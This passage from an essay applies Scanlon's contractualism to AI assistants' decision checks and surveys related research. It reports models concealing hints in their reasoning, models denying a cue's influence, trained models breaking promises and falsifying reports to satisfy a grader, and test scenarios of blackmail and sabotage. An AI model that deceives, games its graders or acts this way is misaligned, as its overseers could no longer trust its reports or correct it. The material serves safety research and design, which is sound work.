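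Researchers can test faithfulness by planting hints and checking whether a model's reasoning mentions the ones that changed its answers. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (unrelated to the fictional Dr. Chen), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. These models mentioned the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. When the hint was a user's suggestion, the overall rate was 53.9%. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

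By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers they showed to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases from the same set of questions in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgement in Young's study, yet its reasoning and its answer diverged in 92.5% of cases. Someone reviewing an assistant's check should therefore see the assistant's reasoning as well as the summary it gives to Mark.

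Those questions were factual, but Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested moral ones in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models from five families which of two groups of people to save from death. They then asked again with a short cue, such as a sentence stating the user's preference for one group, and once more with the cue reversed. They did the same with questions about social bias and with everyday dilemmas. On average, the cues changed the rate at which models chose an option by 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 percentage points on the three sets of questions. Repeating the questions without a cue changed it by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

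Sometimes a cue pushed a model in the opposite direction from the one intended. Blandfort and colleagues sampled these cases and asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence it. In 78% of the sample, the model identified the cue but denied that the cue had affected its choice. GPT-5.2 usually did this, while DeepSeek acknowledged the influence in 92% of the few such cases it produced.

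No single denial can be shown to be false, since the model might have made that choice anyway, but they can't all be true. The models gave these denials after they had chosen, so the result doesn't show how often reasoning written beforehand is misleading. It does show that developers can't rely on asking the assistant whether it would have moved Chen's booking if he had been at his desk. They have to change the calendar to show him there and check whether the assistant still moves the booking.

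They could also borrow the method of reversing cues. They would run the check once with no comment, once with a sentence from Mark in favour of the move, and once with a matching sentence in Chen's favour. If those sentences contain no new facts and the result still changes, a person should look at the case. Letting models reason before answering weakened the effect of users' preferences and emotional appeals, but made the models more likely to follow examples. An assistant that reasons may therefore be affected less by Mark's pleading than by a record of other bookings it has moved.

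Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever training they receive after learning to predict text. Young found that a model's family and training were better predictors than its size of whether it acknowledged hints. Both results could be right, because a model can follow every step it writes without mentioning the hint that led it to write them. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that unfaithful reasoning can still inform people who monitor a model. If an assistant writes that Chen is away and won't notice, a reviewer has learned something important, even if the text omits other influences.

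### How well models represent other people

Even if the reasons reported in a check are the real ones, the check could still be wrong about what Chen would object to. The closest evidence comes from "digital twins", language models that predict how a particular person would answer new questions from what that person has said before. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency when answering the same questions again. A score of 1 then means the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

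*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) collects several results on this scale. Models given an interview with each person scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and 0.86 when also given the person's answers to other surveys. Models given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The score on economic games was 0.66.

The Twin-2K-500 data set contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that LLM digital twins built from it predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, which is about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested. The paper adds that such scores do not establish how far researchers can cut back on asking real people.

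How a model uses what it knows about someone also matters. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, gave exactly the right answer 57.3% of the time when it had a person's full survey, and 62.3% when it had a representation that picked out the earlier answers relevant to each question.

A model can score well on average while capturing little about any individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered study, found that digital twins captured individuals' thinking only minimally better than personas with no personal information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires, and whether they did as well for people with unusually high or low scores. Many models' predictions stayed close to typical answers, which keeps the average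 error low without representing the person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

This is a bigger problem for virtual bargaining than for a justifiability check. An assistant that opens Chloe's archive because it thinks she would agree has to be right about what Chloe herself would accept. A justifiability check relies on generic reasons, so the assistant doesn't need to know her personal tastes. A model that knows what people typically want from a private archive might apply the check quite well.

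But a typical answer differs from a generic reason. People who depend on a wheelchair-accessible laboratory share a generic reason to object to losing a booking there, but a model that predicts what most users of the building would say may leave it out. A check that stays near the average is therefore likely to miss the unusual positions that are already the easiest to overlook. The low score on economic games is also a concern, since these games often involve choices between one's own gains and other people's. Even a perfect prediction of what someone would say would not settle what they could reasonably reject.

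Developers should therefore use these predictions mainly to decide whom to ask. If the check predicts a strong objection from the clinic, someone can phone the clinic. A prediction of no objection is weak evidence that nobody has one.

### What training rewards and what it teaches

Developers might hope to train an assistant to run the check well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the task requires or what it predicts the grader will reward. When both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

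Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. Using thousands of invented documents, they trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy to believe the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what each believes the grader wants, the more the original model was seeking reward. To test the method, they applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though the results for the model trained to please users were mixed.

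They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its work without it. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
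|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports. The effect also appeared with morally unimportant choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in a program, and it tended to grow during training. Training gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference on one such choice from 33 to 86 points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

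These o3 versions were not released products, and most of the tasks involved programming, so the rates may differ a lot for an assistant that manages a calendar. But the late version's honesty clearly depended on what it believed the grader would reward. If developers reward an assistant whenever its proposals pass the justifiability check, the check becomes a grader too. The assistant could then learn which descriptions of its principles pass, and more proposals would get through even though they were no easier to justify to Chen. To avoid this, developers could keep the check's results out of training. They could also adapt the experiment by training one copy of the assistant to believe that the check favours narrow principles and another to believe it favours broad ones, then comparing how the two describe the same booking.

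Other kinds of training have had better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's older Claude models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar stories in which the assistant behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the stories also discussed its values and its reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

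Training was even more efficient with conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of stories resembling it, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

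This gives developers some reason to train an assistant on conversations in which it explains to users like Mark what people like Chen could object to, as well as on examples of leaving bookings alone. But the advice in the experiment was not specifically contractualist, so good ethical explanations of almost any kind might work just as well. The experiment also measured whether the model behaved better, not whether the reasons it gives users caused its behaviour.

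Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training encouraged this. An assistant trained on thousands of thoughtful conversations about other people's objections might still learn to write principles just narrow enough to pass the check, such as one that covers only the second week of March, if developers then rewarded it for every proposal that passed.

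## Cases where the test gives the wrong answer or leaves someone out

An assistant could describe its principle honestly, know exactly what everyone affected would object to, and still reach the wrong answer, because the test itself might be wrong. Since Scanlon's 1998 book, critics have looked for such cases, mostly in choices between one person and many, duties to help strangers, risky policies, and harm to animals or people not yet born.

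One clear counterexample is enough to refute a criterion of wrongness, since a criterion has to fit all wrong acts and no others. A check can be useful despite known errors because developers can allow for them, though they can't write a rule to cover an error they haven't noticed. Which errors they can tolerate depends on what the check is allowed to do. If it passes a bad action, another part of the AI system's guidance can still stop that action, but if it has a veto and blocks a good action, nothing else in the guidance can reverse the decision.

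### Choosing between one person and many

In a case from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Most people think she should go to the five.

Scanlon's 1998 theory had trouble explaining why a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one should save the five, because it compared objections one against one. Each of the five could object to a principle that let the lifeguard leave her to drown, but the lone swimmer could make the same objection just as strongly. None of the five could add that four other people would die too, because their deaths wouldn't happen to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only principle nobody could reject might then be to toss a coin, since any other would give somebody less than an even chance.

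In 1998 Scanlon tried to avoid this result with a tie-breaker. If there were one swimmer on each rock, their claims would balance. If a second swimmer joined one of them and made no difference to what the lifeguard did, she could complain that the lifeguard was ignoring her. In his 2025 paper, Scanlon accepts Michael Otsuka's criticism that this argument gives no single swimmer a sufficient personal reason to reject the principle. He now thinks the complaint shows that comparing claims one against one fails to take everyone's reasons into account.

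In another case, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts a football match. A utilitarian would leave him there if enough people were enjoying the match. Part of the appeal of comparing objections one against one is that it avoids this result, because no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's, however many viewers there are.

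Parfit thinks this misdiagnoses the utilitarian's mistake. In his view, the mistake is ignoring how benefits are distributed, not counting how many people benefit. He imagines that Jack and a million other 25-year-olds will all die at 30 without treatment. Doctors can either let Jack live to 70 and do nothing for the others, or let everyone live to 35. Jack stands to lose 35 years, and each of the others stands to lose only five. Comparing people one against one therefore favours treating Jack, a conclusion Parfit calls "clearly false".

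Parfit would prefer the second treatment even if it helped only six people besides Jack and so added 35 years of life in total, five fewer than the first treatment. He gives more weight to people who are worse off, and these six would otherwise die as young as Jack. If the others were going to live to 70 anyway, he would find it fairly plausible to give Jack his 40 years rather than give twenty people five more years each.

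### How Scanlon now counts people

Scanlon still holds that people can reject a principle only for reasons of their own, but he has changed what they must take into account when they do.

Scanlon starts with a father who would like to stay at work and revise a paper, but his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. Together, these two reasons may be enough to justify his going home, even if neither would be alone. Scanlon thinks it should be uncontroversial that one person's reasons add up in this way.

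Suppose the lone swimmer wants to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the five. She has to take everyone's reasons into account, so each of the five gives *her* a reason not to reject it. One of these balances her own reason to be saved, and four are left over. So it would be unreasonable for her to reject the principle, and the lifeguard may save the five.

It is harder to show that the lifeguard *must* save the larger group. Suppose there are four swimmers on one rock and three on the other. Wendy, one of the four, wants to reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the three. The three swimmers' reasons add up against her. Her companions also want to live, but she can't add their reasons to her objection because they aren't hers, so she seems to have one reason against three.

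Scanlon's solution is to include Wendy's companions when working out how her rejection would affect others. If she rejects the principle, the three on the other rock die, but her three companions live. These effects balance, leaving only Wendy's own reason, so she can reject the principle. Each of her companions can do the same, so the lifeguard would wrong all four by saving the three.

Reasons against rejecting a principle therefore add up, but reasons for rejecting it do not. In the rocks case, this gives the same verdict as counting people. But Scanlon's explanation is that the lifeguard wrongs particular people, while a utilitarian's is that she brings about a worse total.

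Similar reasoning could give Parfit the answer he wants about Jack. One of the million could object to losing her five years, and the years that the others would gain could balance Jack's loss. But the argument about the rocks works because every swimmer stands to lose the same thing. When the harms are unequal, someone has to decide how many people's five years balance Jack's 35, or how many cases of paraplegia balance a death. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to decide this.

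An exchange rate could also bring back the problem of Jones. With enough viewers, the other viewers' enjoyment might balance his pain, and any one viewer could then object to interrupting the match. Scanlon answers that reasons add up only if they are *relevant* to the decision. The station has led viewers to expect the whole match, and may have charged them for it. But relieving Jones's pain is a good enough reason to disappoint them, so they have no claims left to add up. If even these claims don't count, he argues, neither does the enjoyment of strangers who were promised nothing. Viewers' claims do count when the station schedules routine maintenance, because the need for maintenance doesn't cancel what the station owes them.

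This gives the right answer about Jones, but Scanlon seems to compare Jones's pain with what the station owes each viewer separately. If so, he still uses one-against-one comparison to decide which reasons count. He also regards relevance as a broadly moral question, because it depends on more than the size of a harm. He doesn't think this makes contractualism circular as long as it can answer that question itself. He thinks it can in Jones's case, but allows that it may not in general.

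For anyone who is sure that the lifeguard should save the five, the rocks case refutes the criterion that compares objections one against one. The case doesn't refute the revised criterion, but that criterion is harder to refute partly because it leaves more open. If a critic finds a case where the revised criterion seems to count too many people or too few, Scanlon can reply that some of the reasons weren't relevant or that the exchange rate was wrong.

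A developer might still want a check that compares one person's objection with another's, as the framework by Marcos-Vidal and colleagues does, because a program can do this without being told how many small harms equal a large one. In the rocks case, the strongest objections on each side are equal, so the check passes both options, including the wrong one. A separate rule to save the greater number when the harms are equal would correct this error.

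In Jack's case, the check flags the treatment that helps a million people, because Jack has the strongest objection to it. That does little harm if the flag goes to a doctor who knows that the check doesn't consider how many people are affected. If the check could block the treatment, a million people would each lose five years, and no other rule in the guidance could prevent it.

### How much people must give up

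Comparing burdens can also produce duties that seem far too heavy. Scanlon discusses a case of Parfit's in which Grey could give White an organ, losing a few years of life so that White would gain many more. Most people would admire Grey for donating but don't think he has to. Yet if whoever bears the much greater burden can reject a principle, White could apparently reject any principle that let Grey keep his organ. The same argument would apply to Grey's savings and free time.

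Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only one donation and leaves out the general effects of the principle, under which White could keep his new organ only until somebody else would benefit more from it. Scanlon compares White to the borrower in Kant's example, who wants to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone knew that such promises were permissible, nobody would lend him anything.

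Saving a drowning child is different, because a general duty to rescue doesn't cancel the benefit to the child, and the burden on passers-by is small. So Scanlon's reply allows Grey to keep his organ but still requires passers-by to save the child.

The reply treats each person as both a possible donor and a possible recipient, with the same reasons on each side. But Scanlon's theory has no veil of ignorance, and White knows that he is ill. If he is unlikely ever to be a suitable donor, he has much to gain from a claim on other people's organs and little to lose. Scanlon could answer that only generic reasons count, but White's reasons are generic too, because anyone might come to need an organ.

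The reply also helps less with money than with organs. Someone who gets food because of a donation has benefited, even if she must later help a person who is hungrier. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Elizabeth Ashford's argument for a much stricter principle than Scanlon's Rescue Principle, one that requires people to prevent very bad things even at great sacrifice, such as most of their income and much of their spare time. It is hard to see how a donor could reasonably reject this principle if the alternative is someone's agonising death. Thomas Nagel suspects that, as the world is now, every principle of aid either requires too much of the rich or provides too little for the destitute. If he is right, someone can reasonably reject each of them, and the criterion does not settle what aid people owe.

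Scanlon does not think a theory is mistaken just because it demands a lot, since under a less demanding one, people in need would have to accept going without. A demanding verdict is therefore a reason to reject the criterion only for someone who is more confident that the verdict is false than that the argument for it is sound. Many people are that confident that Grey need not give up an organ, but they have less reason to be confident that they need not give away money they would hardly miss.

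A check that counted failures to help would be almost useless to an AI agent that makes purchases. If a user asked it to book a holiday, the people whom the money could save would have a much stronger objection to the booking than the user would have to staying at home. Developers can foresee this error, and could have the check consider only people whom an action would harm, with a separate rule for emergencies that the agent comes across. But their reason would be to keep the agent usable, which does not show that users owe strangers nothing more.

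Small demands that add up are easier to miss. Scanlon notes that a sacrifice that matters little once may seriously affect someone's life if a principle requires it repeatedly. His example is a person who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. Whether or not she must keep rescuing them, she can object to a principle that lets everyone else do nothing to provide a fence or a lifeguard. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their framework evaluates one action at a time and so misses cumulative effects.

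Suppose an assistant for a block of flats keeps asking a man who works from home to take in parcels, let in a plumber or watch a child for ten minutes. His objection to each request is weak, so the check passes them all, though together they take up his mornings. To notice the problem, developers would have to look at all the assistant's requests to each person together.

### Risk before and after the event

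Suppose a health service wants to replace the nurses on its telephone advice line with an AI system. It would save each of its ten million users three hours of waiting a year. But each year it would wrongly tell ten of them to stay at home with a condition that kills them, a mistake the nurses don't make. Nobody can know beforehand who the ten will be.

Contractualists disagree about when to imagine people making their objections. Some judge a policy by its outcomes (*ex post*), so they imagine people objecting once they know what has happened to them. Others judge it by people's prospects (*ex ante*), so they imagine people objecting beforehand, knowing only how likely each outcome is.

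The health service could not justify the system if we judge by outcomes, because ten people can object that they died because of it, while the strongest objection to keeping the nurses is three hours of waiting. If we judge by prospects, we compare each user's one-in-a-million chance of being among the ten with the three hours the system saves her. Someone with 40 years left has about 350,000 hours to live, so the risk shortens her life by 0.35 hours on average, or 21 minutes. This comparison is crude, since death is bad in ways that lost hours don't measure, but many people would probably accept the risk.

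Scanlon judged by outcomes in 1998, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he and most other contractualists now judge by prospects, or by both. Judging by outcomes seems to rule out even driving, since in a large city some careful driver will eventually kill somebody. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma. Judging by outcomes makes it difficult to justify the risks most public policy creates, but judging only by prospects makes it unclear how contractualism differs from adding up gains and losses. In the advice line case, for example, every user has the same prospects, so a utilitarian could multiply one user's expected gain by ten million and reach the same verdict.

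Judging by prospects can also give the wrong answer. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) discusses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains one hidden mine. Only one villager can remove it, and she is sure to catch pneumonia if she goes out. If she stays in bed, the mine will give one labourer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If pneumonia counts as a burden of 1, each labourer has a 1% chance of a burden of 10, which is an expected burden of 0.1. On this test, the villager therefore has the strongest objection and may stay in bed. But one labourer is certain to be injured, and it is hard to see why not knowing which one should matter.

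The health service would find the advice line easiest to justify if it never looked for patterns in the system's fatal mistakes. Suppose those mistakes all involve a rare heart condition that 2,000 of the users have. Each of these users has a 1 in 200 chance of dying because of the system, which means losing about 1,750 hours of life on average to save three hours. Once the service knows this, these users can reasonably reject the system, but until then their prospects look the same as everyone else's. Patients could therefore reasonably reject a principle that permitted the service not to look for such patterns.

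Suikkanen proposes judging by outcomes while also letting people object to having been exposed to a risk. If someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger and the gun doesn't fire, the stranger still has a complaint. Suikkanen applies this to philosopher Johann Frick's example of a choice between two vaccines for a million children. One vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. The other would give each child a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying and leave the survivors unharmed. The second seems better, though about a thousand children would die. On Suikkanen's view, a child who got the first vaccine could object both to the paralysis and to having faced a certainty of it. These two objections together could outweigh another child's objection to dying after facing a small risk of death.

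This comes close to counting the paralysis twice. It is also little help with the advice line case, because losing three hours, plus having been certain to lose them, can hardly outweigh a death. Suikkanen replies to a similar objection about flying by saying that such activities also save lives. That would help here only if the system caught some emergencies that the nurses would have missed. He adds that his view can match whichever verdicts turn out to be plausible, depending on how much a risk counts. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it gives little help to a health service that doesn't already know the right verdict.

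Frick draws a different conclusion from a case about miners. A mining company can pay to rescue Gareth, who is trapped, or spend the money on safety measures that would cut every other miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, the measures would save two lives on average. With a million, they would save 20,000. If we judge by each person's prospects, Gareth has the strongest objection in both cases, because he faces almost certain death and nobody else's risk changes by more than two percentage points. Frick doesn't accept that the company should rescue Gareth rather than save 20,000 others. He concludes that being justifiable to each person is only one part of what makes an act right, and that other people's well-being can outweigh it. This abandons justifiability to each person as the criterion of wrongness, but it suits a check whose result is one consideration among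 several.

So judging by outcomes forbids too much, judging by prospects permits the villager to stay in bed, and contractualists have not agreed on a criterion that avoids both problems. A developer can use both criteria for different questions. The health service could use prospects to help decide whether to introduce the system, and outcomes to work out what it would owe the people who die and their families. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects cannot explain why victims of risky practices should receive compensation. Judging by outcomes easily explains why they should. If the service paid each of the ten families £1 million, it would cost £1 per user, and no user's objection to paying £1 is as strong as a bereaved family's objection to getting nothing.

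A check based on outcomes should not have a veto, because it would block almost anything the service did that carried a small risk of death. Basing the check on prospects would block less, but it would miss a danger to a small group if nobody had assessed that group separately.

### Animals and people not yet born

Suppose a supermarket's AI purchasing agent can make eggs slightly cheaper by switching to a farm with smaller cages. Customers gain a little and no person has a strong objection, so the check allows the switch.

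Scanlon says that contractualism applies only to rational beings, because only they can have reason to accept or reject moral standards. He still thinks that what happens to nonrational animals, such as hens, can give us reasons that are morally objectionable to ignore, but these belong to a wider part of morality that he says he has no account of. In 1998 he suggested that a trustee could object on an animal's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, utilitarians find this too indirect. They think small cages are bad because the hens suffer in them, whatever a trustee could say.

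Cases like this refute contractualism as a criterion for all wrong acts, but not as a criterion for what people owe one another. If cheaper eggs matter a great deal to poor families, someone still has to weigh the families' reasons against the hens' suffering, but Scanlon's narrower criterion covers only the families.

This error is one of the easiest to tolerate in a check, because developers know about it and a separate rule on animal welfare can stop the switch even if the check has passed it. Developers could also add a trustee for the hens to the check. The utilitarian complaint would then matter less, because the trustee would only have to draw attention to the hens' suffering, not explain why it is bad.

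Future people are a harder case because Scanlon means his theory to include them. If a power station will leak radiation in 200 years, the people it harms could reasonably reject a principle that permitted building it. The difficulty comes when a choice also affects who will exist.

Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The selfish one is somewhat better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. Over that time, the choice would affect which people met and when they had children, so different people would be born under each policy. Those born under the selfish policy would have lives worth living and would not have existed without it, so it would not make them worse off. The people who would have had better lives under the other policy would never exist, so they could not object either. The selfish policy seems wrong, yet nobody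 seems to have a personal reason to reject a principle that permits it.

Parfit's remedy is to let existing people object that the selfish policy makes things go much worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Scanlon excludes such objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether a theory that admitted them would keep what attracts people to contractualism over rule consequentialism.

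Another remedy appeals to respect. In the Encyclopedia's example, Mary could have a healthy child in summer, but she finds that mildly inconvenient and has a different child in winter, who suffers serious ailments. Perhaps she shows too little respect for her future child, whoever that turns out to be. But contractualists still have to explain how the winter child could complain of this, since he would not have existed if she had chosen summer.

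This is a more serious problem for the criterion than the hens are. Scanlon could say that the selfish policy is wrong only in some wider sense, but his account would then exclude a case that looks very much like failing to give other people what we owe them.

Contractualism may work better here as a check than as a theory of wrongness. Whoever runs the check could list "people living in 2150" as one of the affected positions and consider what anyone in that position would have reason to want. They would then record a strong objection to the selfish policy, and could flag that policy for review without first solving the puzzle that those particular people would not exist under the other policy.

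Virtual bargaining is harder to adapt, because the Nash product that Levine and colleagues use needs a baseline for each person. Someone who would exist under only one of the policies has no clear baseline.

Listing future positions does not help with human extinction. As the Encyclopedia notes, if people today ignore a risk of extinction and it happens, no future people will exist to object. The check could record the objections of people who would die in the catastrophe, but nobody would be living in 2150. For the 2150 position, it might therefore find a stronger objection to a policy that left people badly off than to one that left nobody alive. Developers would need a separate rule about extinction, and the check's results would not prompt them to write one.
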